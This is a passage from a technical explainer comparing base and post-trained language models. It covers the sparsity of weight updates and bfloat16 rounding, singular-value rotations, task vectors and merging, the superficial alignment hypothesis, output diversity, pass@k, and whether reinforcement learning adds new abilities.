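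The table gives some of their results, with a second count at a much finer tolerance. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO is based on, and KTO trains a model on single answers marked good or bad.

| Trained model | Method | Started from | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | GRPO | SFT model | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | SFT model | 80.8% | 52.5% |
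| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | SFT model | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | base model | 86.0% | not given |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | SFT model | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | SFT model | 96.0% | 71.8% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most striking case because it had more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no SFT. The changes are spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. The rank of the updates, meaning the number of independent directions in each matrix, is also 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't change each matrix in only a few directions, but the high rank shows little else, because changes scattered at random over a fifth of a large matrix would almost always have full rank too.

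Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights needed to be trainable. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the run from the same starting model with all the other weights frozen. With DPO, the repeat run averaged 41.9 over five tests, against 40.3 for the original. With PRIME, a form of RLVR that also rewards intermediate steps, the repeat run scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, against 69.8% for the original. Training only the weights that had changed was therefore enough to produce the gains.

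The repeated run also ended close to the original, with 94.0% of weights matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of these weights matched automatically because the frozen weights couldn't change. If the experiment froze about 80% of weights, roughly the share unchanged in the released Tülu 3 8B model, the two DPO runs matched on about 70% of the rest.

### How rounding hides small changes

Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the number. A weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$ has neighbours $2^{e-7}$ away, so it must move about half that, $2^{e-8}$, before it rounds to a different value. For example, a weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, so it must move about $2^{-14}$, or 0.00006, for its stored value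 to change.

Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is typical of reinforcement learning, the stored value of our example weight changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction. At one hundred-thousandth, it changes after about 6. If each step of one millionth went up or down at random, the change would take nearly 4,000 steps on average.

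Two steps in the same direction would change this weight at Olmo 3 Think's peak learning rate for SFT. At its peak rate for DPO, the same change would take more than 760 such steps, out of roughly 1,200 in the whole stage. DPO probably left most weights of this size at their old stored values, even though it clearly improved the model's programming.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, observed this in GRPO runs on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. Standard training keeps a second copy of the weights in a more precise 32-bit format, where the small updates add up. In pure bfloat16 training, rounding would erase them each time. The share of weights unchanged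 after a whole run is much lower than 99%.

Rounding probably also explains why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no change in normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. The weights in these layers are often near 1, and a weight just above 1 has to move 0.0039 before its stored value changes. That takes nearly 4,000 steps of one millionth, all in the same direction. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that SFT hardly changes these layers either, so this isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

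A fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ can miss large relative changes in small weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although bfloat16 can distinguish the two values. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a weight as unchanged only if it moved by no more than a thousandth of its size, which in bfloat16 means that the stored value must be identical. By this measure, 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RLVR and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. With the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B and 70.3% in DeepCoder-1.5B, both trained with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues' measure lowers these figures to 53.8% and 45.5%.

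When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, because updates previously lost to rounding became large enough to change the stored weights. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits, with no improvement on the task. The dense gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured suggest that nearly all weights receive updates, most of them too small to survive rounding, contrary to Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that about 70% of the weights remained untouched throughout a PRIME run.

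### Learning rate or the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of weight changes mainly to training on answers the model was already likely to give. The KL penalty made little difference. A GRPO run with it left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and one without it left 68.8% unchanged. The source of the answers had a larger effect. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, far more than ordinary SFT, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left less than 8% unchanged. This fits the theory that the source of the answers matters as much as the loss function.

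Miahi and Belilovsky tested the on-policy explanation more directly by training a model on answers written by a copy of itself up to 31 steps old. More than 98.5% of weights still looked the same after each step. This suggests that sparse updates don't require answers from the current model, though a slightly older copy's answers are still much closer to what the model would write than those of another company's model. The learning rate is a rival explanation, since comparisons of public models don't hold it fixed. Miahi and Belilovsky also found that GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so reinforcement learning updates may look sparse partly because training only works at low learning rates.

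The shares of weights that SFT and RLVR leave unchanged also overlap more than the headline ranges suggest. Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RLVR model with 46.5%, both trained on mathematics. An outsider couldn't reliably tell from this share alone which method a developer had used.

### Which directions change

A weight matrix can change a great deal through small shifts in many entries, so researchers also look at the matrix as a whole. The singular value decomposition writes it as

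$$W = U\Sigma V^T = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T.$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The terms with the largest singular values give the matrix's main directions.

Zhu and colleagues explain RLVR's changes with a three-part theory. First, each on-policy update changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty, because it reweights answers the model already gives and clipping limits each step. Second, the structure left by pretraining steers these small updates away from the main directions, where they would change the outputs most. Third, rounding hides the smallest updates and makes the rest look sparse.

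The mathematics behind the second part limits how far the top $k$ directions can turn:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the largest angle of rotation and $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the size of the update, measured by its largest singular value. The inequality holds for any update of that size, including one from SFT at a low learning rate, so it explains why small updates preserve the main directions but doesn't show that reinforcement learning in particular avoids changing them.

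Better evidence comes from measurements by Zhu and colleagues, who compared SFT and RLVR versions of Qwen3-14B that performed about equally well on mathematics. RLVR turned the main directions of the weight matrices only slightly and left the singular values almost identical, while SFT changed both much more. Models trained with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, were as stable as the RLVR models, so the result isn't limited to training with checkable answers.

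They also located the individual weights that contribute most to the main directions, and found that RLVR changed fewer of these than chance would predict. This result is harder to interpret because such weights tend to be large, and large weights must move further before bfloat16 registers a change. A training experiment avoids that problem by restricting which weights RLVR can change in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training only the half of the weights that contribute most to the main directions gave an average score of 53.8 on four mathematics tests, compared with 55.4 for training only the other half and 57.4 for training all the weights. The first run's lower score than the second supports the theory, but it still did fairly well using only the weights that RLVR supposedly avoids.

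### Whether SFT and reinforcement learning differ in kind

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, a study first released in 2025, argue that SFT and reinforcement learning have essentially the same effect on the weights. They describe both with one approximate formula:

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (UQ)(\alpha\Sigma)(VQ)^T.$$

Training multiplies all the singular values by about the same number $\alpha$ and applies the same rotation $Q$ to the input and output directions. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, replacing the trained singular values with rescaled ones from the base model barely changed accuracy on school mathematics, which went from 85.1% to 85.6%. Undoing the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices reduced accuracy to zero, and rotating that side to match the other restored it to 84.5%.

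Most of the paper's evidence comes from supervised training. The claim about reinforcement learning rests mainly on comparisons of three models with their base versions. One of these models, DeepSeekMath 7B RL, started from an SFT model, so a comparison with the original base would include the effect of SFT.

Much of the pattern would also follow from almost any small change to a matrix. Write the change in the base model's own directions as $E = U^T\Delta W V$. For a square matrix, let $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ be the small rotations between directions $i$ and $j$ on the output and input sides. To a first approximation,

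$$a_{ij}+b_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij}+E_{ji}}{\sigma_j-\sigma_i}, \qquad a_{ij}-b_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij}-E_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}.$$

If the two singular values are 1.00 and 1.01, the first formula divides by 0.01 and the second by 2.01. The shared rotation, which is half the sum of the two sides' rotations, is then typically about 100 times as large as the difference between them. Large matrices have many singular values close together, so one would expect both SFT and reinforcement learning to produce matching rotations. The largest singular values are usually further apart, which fits He and Cao's observation that the main directions rotate least.

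The measurements in the two studies don't conflict, because He and Cao describe the form of the change, while Zhu and colleagues measure its size. An unchanged matrix fits He and Cao's formula perfectly, with $\alpha = 1$ and no rotation, so the closer fit they report for reinforcement learning is consistent with smaller changes.

The interpretations do conflict. He and Cao infer from the shared formula that the two methods are effectively equivalent, but that doesn't follow, because one method may rotate the matrix much further than the other. Zhu and colleagues' claim that SFT targets the main directions is also too strong if those directions rotate less than the rest. SFT probably disturbs the main directions more than reinforcement learning does, but disturbs the lesser directions even more than the main ones.

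### Continued pretraining

Comparable figures for continued pretraining are scarce, and none of these researchers set out to measure it. Wu and colleagues report that only 2.3% of weights are the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They label this pair SFT, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is itself a base model and appears to be Qwen2.5-7B trained further on mathematical text. It is unsurprising that so many weights changed, given the learning rates developers use for this kind of training. At the peak learning rate of Olmo 3's midtraining, a single full-sized step would move a weight of 0.02 more than three times the distance needed to change its stored value.

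He and Cao used the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the same two models as an example of different pretraining. They found neither uniform scaling nor closely matching rotations between the two models. If the mathematical model did start from the general one, then continued pretraining can erase the pattern that survives SFT, and this would weaken any provenance test based on that pattern.

### Adding and subtracting changes

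The difference between a model's weights before and after training is called a task vector:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Researchers can scale such a vector, add it to another model that started from the same base, or combine several. If the result has the abilities of both models, the changes must be at least partly separable.

Even when SFT changes nearly every weight, much of the update is dispensable. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes DARE, a method that resets a random share $p$ of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, DARE removes nine changes in ten and makes the tenth ten times larger, which leaves the average update the same. The SFT models kept most of their performance even after losing most of their changes.

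Wu and colleagues found that RLVR models are harder to merge than SFT models, even though RLVR updates are sparse. Merging two 7-billion-parameter SFT models gave higher accuracy in school mathematics than the average of the two, whereas merging two RLVR models gave lower accuracy than their average with every standard method tested. The updates from separate RLVR runs were almost at right angles to each other in every layer.

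This is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found between runs. When they repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights changed by one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. Averaging two updates at right angles halves each one, and neither reinforces the other, which may be part of why the merged RLVR models did worse.

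*Chat Vector* (2023) applies the same arithmetic across two kinds of training. Starting from a base model such as Llama 2, one copy goes through continued pretraining in a new language. The developer then subtracts the original base weights from those of the official chat model, which has been through SFT and RLHF, and adds the difference to the copy:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{continued}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

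According to *Chat Vector*, the resulting model follows instructions in the new language and also takes on the chat model's training to be helpful and harmless, without further SFT or RLHF. The same sum also equals the chat model plus the changes from continued pretraining. If those changes are small, the chat behaviour should survive, so a harder test is whether the new language knowledge does too.

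*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports mixed results from adding chat vectors to Qwen3 models that had been through continued pretraining for Cantonese. The merged 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.18% above the official model that supplied its chat vector. The merged 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.55% below the official model that supplied its vector, with the losses concentrated in the English version of MMLU. The larger model activates only some of its parameters for each token, and its chat vector came from a version trained to reason at length. Either difference could have contributed to the lower score.

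## Comparisons of outputs: what the trained model says that the base model would not

The share of weights that changed doesn't reliably predict what a user would notice, so researchers also compare the text that base and derived models write. At most positions in a chat model's answer, its base model would rank the same token first, but it would rarely write the whole answer itself. A chat model's repeated answers to one prompt are also usually much more alike than its base model's. Researchers disagree about whether post-training adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to elicit.

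### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when talking to people. If it is true, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

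"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports the results of SFT on Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with only 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

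Training on 1,000 examples can produce an assistant whose answers people like. Their preference is weaker evidence about where the assistant's abilities came from, because people judge tone and layout as well as substance, and comparing chatbots doesn't show what the base model could already do.

### Base ranks

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model answer a prompt, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. A base rank of 1 means that both models would have chosen the same token. They called a position shifted if the base rank was greater than 3.

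Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, checking how the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions, second or third at 14.5%, and lower at 7.8%. Across three pairs of models, the share of tokens ranked below third was 5% to 8%. One of the three tuned models had been trained with RLHF and the other two with SFT alone, so at this coarse level the method made little difference.

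Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic. They included "Thank", "However" and "Remember", the openings of numbered lists, and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the base model also ranked the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length first. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from the base model.

The method makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model predicts each token from what the tuned model has already written, so it never has to start the answer or determine its content. Fluent text also contains many tokens that any competent model would predict, such as the second half of a long word. Scoring an unrelated writer's text the same way would show how much of the 77.7% comes from such tokens. Ranks also hide changes in probability. If training raises a token's probability from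 40% to 99%, its rank stays at 1, even though the model has gone from giving varied answers to giving nearly the same one every time.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, applies a similar test to RLVR but compares probabilities instead of ranks. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

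Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't depend on the order of the two models and can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The team took answers that two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B wrote to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and compared each version with the base model at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with GRPO, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with looser clipping and no KL penalty. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, and these were spread throughout the answer.

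The team computed these figures after removing the unlikely tokens from each distribution, as sampling programs do. If both models are confident of the same token, removing the others makes their distributions identical. The pattern held when the team used estimates of the full distributions, so the removal alone doesn't explain it.

Where the RLVR models did differ from the base model, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The changed tokens were often common function words and terms used in reasoning, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes an exception, an RLVR variant called RLRT that is designed to encourage exploration. On 30 hard mathematics problems, RLRT raised tokens with a base-model probability below 0.1% to first place more than ten times as often as the other methods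 tested.

### Where in the answer the models differ

Training tends to change the start of an answer most. In Lin and colleagues' models, the KL divergence between the base and tuned models fell as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token had an average rank better than fifth among the base model's predictions. *Sparse but Critical* reports a similar peak at the start for RLVR, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

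Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the divergence at each token between two base models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and their chat versions. They used 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers that a chat model would normally refuse to write. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens of the answers than later on.

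Safety training can change a response along its whole length. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train models to reason about safety, and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but remains very low on general prompts. The early peak in the older chat models therefore reflects how developers trained them and isn't inherent to safety training.

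### Prompting the base model instead

If a base model can already produce most of an answer, a suitable prompt might replace training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens with general instructions and three sample answers in a chatbot's style. OpenAI models scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, and the table gives the averages.

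| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest base model and all of it for the other two. On safety alone, Llama 2 7B scored 4.29 with three examples in the prompt and 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for the RLHF version. Lin and colleagues say that code, mathematics and agents may still need training, and they don't recommend replacing it with prompts everywhere.

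Scores given by a language model are also a poor test of whether answers are right. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy then got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to that test using the judging prompt from the LIMA work, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24%.

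Raghavendra and colleagues also ran SFT with growing numbers of examples and sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. Accuracy on mathematics, code and multi-step questions rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best.

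That is fair if the hypothesis means that a few examples are enough to reach the best performance possible. But a rising score doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability before. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that further training may have taught the models to apply reasoning they already had. To tell whether training added an ability or taught the model to use an existing one, we need to look at everything the base model can produce, not just its most likely answer.

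### Loss of variety

A base model given the same prompt many times produces a wide range of answers, and post-training usually narrows that range. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists earlier findings of this narrowing. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. West and Potts (2025) found that base models produced more diverse outputs than aligned ones. Other researchers attributed the narrowing to SFT or DPO, depending on the task they studied.

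To find where models lose diversity, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers and used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of these lists. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or added.

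| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three methods and ended with similar diversity, but they lost it at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. The Think version's SFT answers came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from more sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and regained a median of 40% of the diversity that model had lost. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that the loss doesn't always come from the same method.

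RLVR applied directly to the base model preserved most of the variety in its outputs, partly because it barely changed those outputs on many tasks. On story writing, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, and a language-model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost 63% of their diversity on the same task and won more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero training did not reward good stories, so it did little to change how the models wrote them.

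Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, so the models had mainly narrowed their range of good answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and most of the loss came from getting rid of wrong programs.

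The narrowing is also easy to miss because it affects meaning more than wording. In Think's stories, the measured diversity of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the final models. The real gap is probably larger, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, and the base model's recommended setting of 1.0 produces more varied text.

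Human judges could add to the problem in RLHF. Suppose that they slightly prefer text that sounds familiar, so the reward includes an extra term $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The best model under the KL penalty then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

When $\alpha = \beta$, if the reference model gave two equally good answers in a ratio of 5 to 1, the trained model gives them in a ratio of 25 to 1. A mild preference for typical answers among human raters can therefore greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers when $\beta$ is small. It can't explain the loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think, because most of that loss happened during SFT and no human judged the model's preference pairs.

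SFT can make a model's outputs less varied if it goes on too long. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately trained checkpoint with one trained until its loss was almost zero. The extra training cut the average entropy of the next token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across possible tokens, from 0.184 to 0.024. Accuracy on the first attempt at a mathematics test rose from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%.

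Developers can also reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supplements the usual reward with a bonus for novel text. In four Gemma and Llama models, diversity was 6% to 18% higher than after ordinary RLHF. Some of the loss of diversity under RLHF therefore results from what developers choose to reward.

### Repeated sampling and pass@k

Lost variety matters most when a user can try many times and keep the best result. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and compute the chance that a random $k$ of them include a right one:

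$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and zero.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 42% | 55% | 99.7% |
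| After RLVR | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it by the eighth. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real models. Their RLVR models clearly beat their base models at pass@1, but the advantage often disappeared when both had enough attempts. They took this as evidence that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, without giving it new ones.

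The same is true of Olmo 3 on easy problems. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model answered 56% of GSM8K problems correctly and the Think version 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every version solved between 94% and 97%. On this test, post-training improved reliability but barely changed which problems the model could solve at all.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the KL-penalised optimum never lowers the total probability of right answers on the training problems. If pass@k falls on those problems, the fall must come from the path of training, not the optimum. On other problems, changes to shared weights can also lower pass@k.

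Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ overstates what base models can do when answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' successful answers for valid reasoning, and Qu recommends doing the same. The practical value of a high pass@$k$ also depends on having some way to recognise the right answer. A student who asks once and can't check the result gets the full benefit of RLVR, even if the base model does as well or better over 256 attempts.

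### Experiments that control what the model can already do

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than reweight existing answers. Qu describes one in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but never the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from pretraining and improved performance both on the first attempt and over many attempts. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning tended to narrow the output instead. The order of stages therefore matters to the dispute, since many RLVR models have been through SFT.

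Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different rewards on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its success rate to 10.2%. Giving partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They argue that the supposed limits of reinforcement learning come from giving rewards only at the end.

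The result calls for some caution because the starting model was already instruction-tuned and could occasionally solve the problem. The researchers also took the five intermediate results from a known solution, so the reward supplied much of that solution. After SFT had nearly eliminated the right answer, neither kind of reward brought it back, although partial credit restored some of the steps.

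Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. This can be measured by testing whether the model ever produces a complete, correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately. A model that sometimes succeeds needs only amplification. A model that can do every step but never puts them together has a composition problem, and one that lacks some of the steps needs further teaching first.

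To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds. Qu gave three small models different amounts of SFT, then applied the same GRPO training to each, rewarding an answer only if every step was right. Before reinforcement learning, all the models in the table could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own. The results are averages over three runs.

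| Model | Combined examples in SFT | pass@1 before → after RL | pass@64 before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Qwen3-1.7B could perform both operations, but it never sampled a complete solution, so it never received a reward. After training on 100 examples that combined the operations, it occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved it substantially. With 300 examples, it already performed well before reinforcement learning, and most of the later gain was at pass@1, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

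Gemma seems to be an exception to the rule, since its pass@64 rose from zero before training to 50% afterwards. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes may have been enough for training to build on. A model that scores zero on a test set can therefore still have a small but usable chance of solving the training problems.

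RLVR raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's pass@64 from 53.3% to 97.1%. This is evidence against the claim that RLVR never extends what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts. But no finite sample, including this one, could show that RLVR produced solutions the model had no chance of writing before.

The second measure in Qu's framework has less support. Some models that had seen the second operation only inside combined examples scored almost zero when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly in longer solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu concedes that testing the steps separately may not predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't already predict. The models are also tiny by current standards and the tasks are artificial, so the thresholds may not apply to large models working on real mathematics or code.

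Qu reports that Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied habits such as checking work and backtracking. Models without these habits gained less from reinforcement learning, and continued pretraining on text rich in them led to much larger gains later. An ability that appears during reinforcement learning may therefore have come from continued pretraining shortly before.

### Small changes in tokens, large changes in answers

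A model can agree with its base at most positions and still behave very differently, because each token affects all those that follow. The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{answers}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{token } t)\big].$$

A near-zero average per token can therefore add up to a large total. At the rate Lin and colleagues measured for Llama 2, a 250-token answer contains about 20 shifted tokens. If the base model gave each of them a 5% chance, the probability of it producing all 20 would be about $10^{-26}$, even when given the tuned model's text before each one. This overstates the difference in content, since the base model could give the same information in other words, but it shows that a high rate of token agreement implies little about whole answers.

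The Qwen Pilot Team tested how token differences between a base model and its RLVR-trained version affect accuracy by replacing some of one model's tokens with the other's. When the base model wrote an answer but took a small fraction of its tokens from the RLVR model, its accuracy rose towards the RLVR model's. A similarly small number of base-model tokens reduced the RLVR model's accuracy to the base model's level. The few positions where the models disagreed were therefore enough to account for the gain from training. Refusals are a simpler case, since changing an opening "Here" to "I cannot" can turn compliance into refusal.

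Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure superficiality by the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program that reaches the target using the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. In this version, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

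The tested checkpoints came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's midtraining on instruction data. On GSM8K, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. This is good evidence that the model already had the ability, because so little information could hardly have taught it arithmetic.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer an earlier objection by Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition, so a task can be easy to adapt to at 70% and hard at 90%. The reply works, but it weakens the hypothesis, which no longer specifies how short the program must be or how high the score must be. Some of the results are also far from superficial. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the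 size of the model itself. Shorter programs may exist, since the method can only find upper limits on the length needed.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to either SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. However, both models saw the GSM8K training problems during post-training, which probably explains part of the effect.

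Lambert makes a related argument in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. On this view, post-training extracts and strengthens useful behaviour that pretraining made possible, but the result is far from superficial. Lambert's example is OLMoE, an earlier Allen Institute model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of its pretraining unchanged. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also teach a base model to reason at length, which improves its scores on many other tests.

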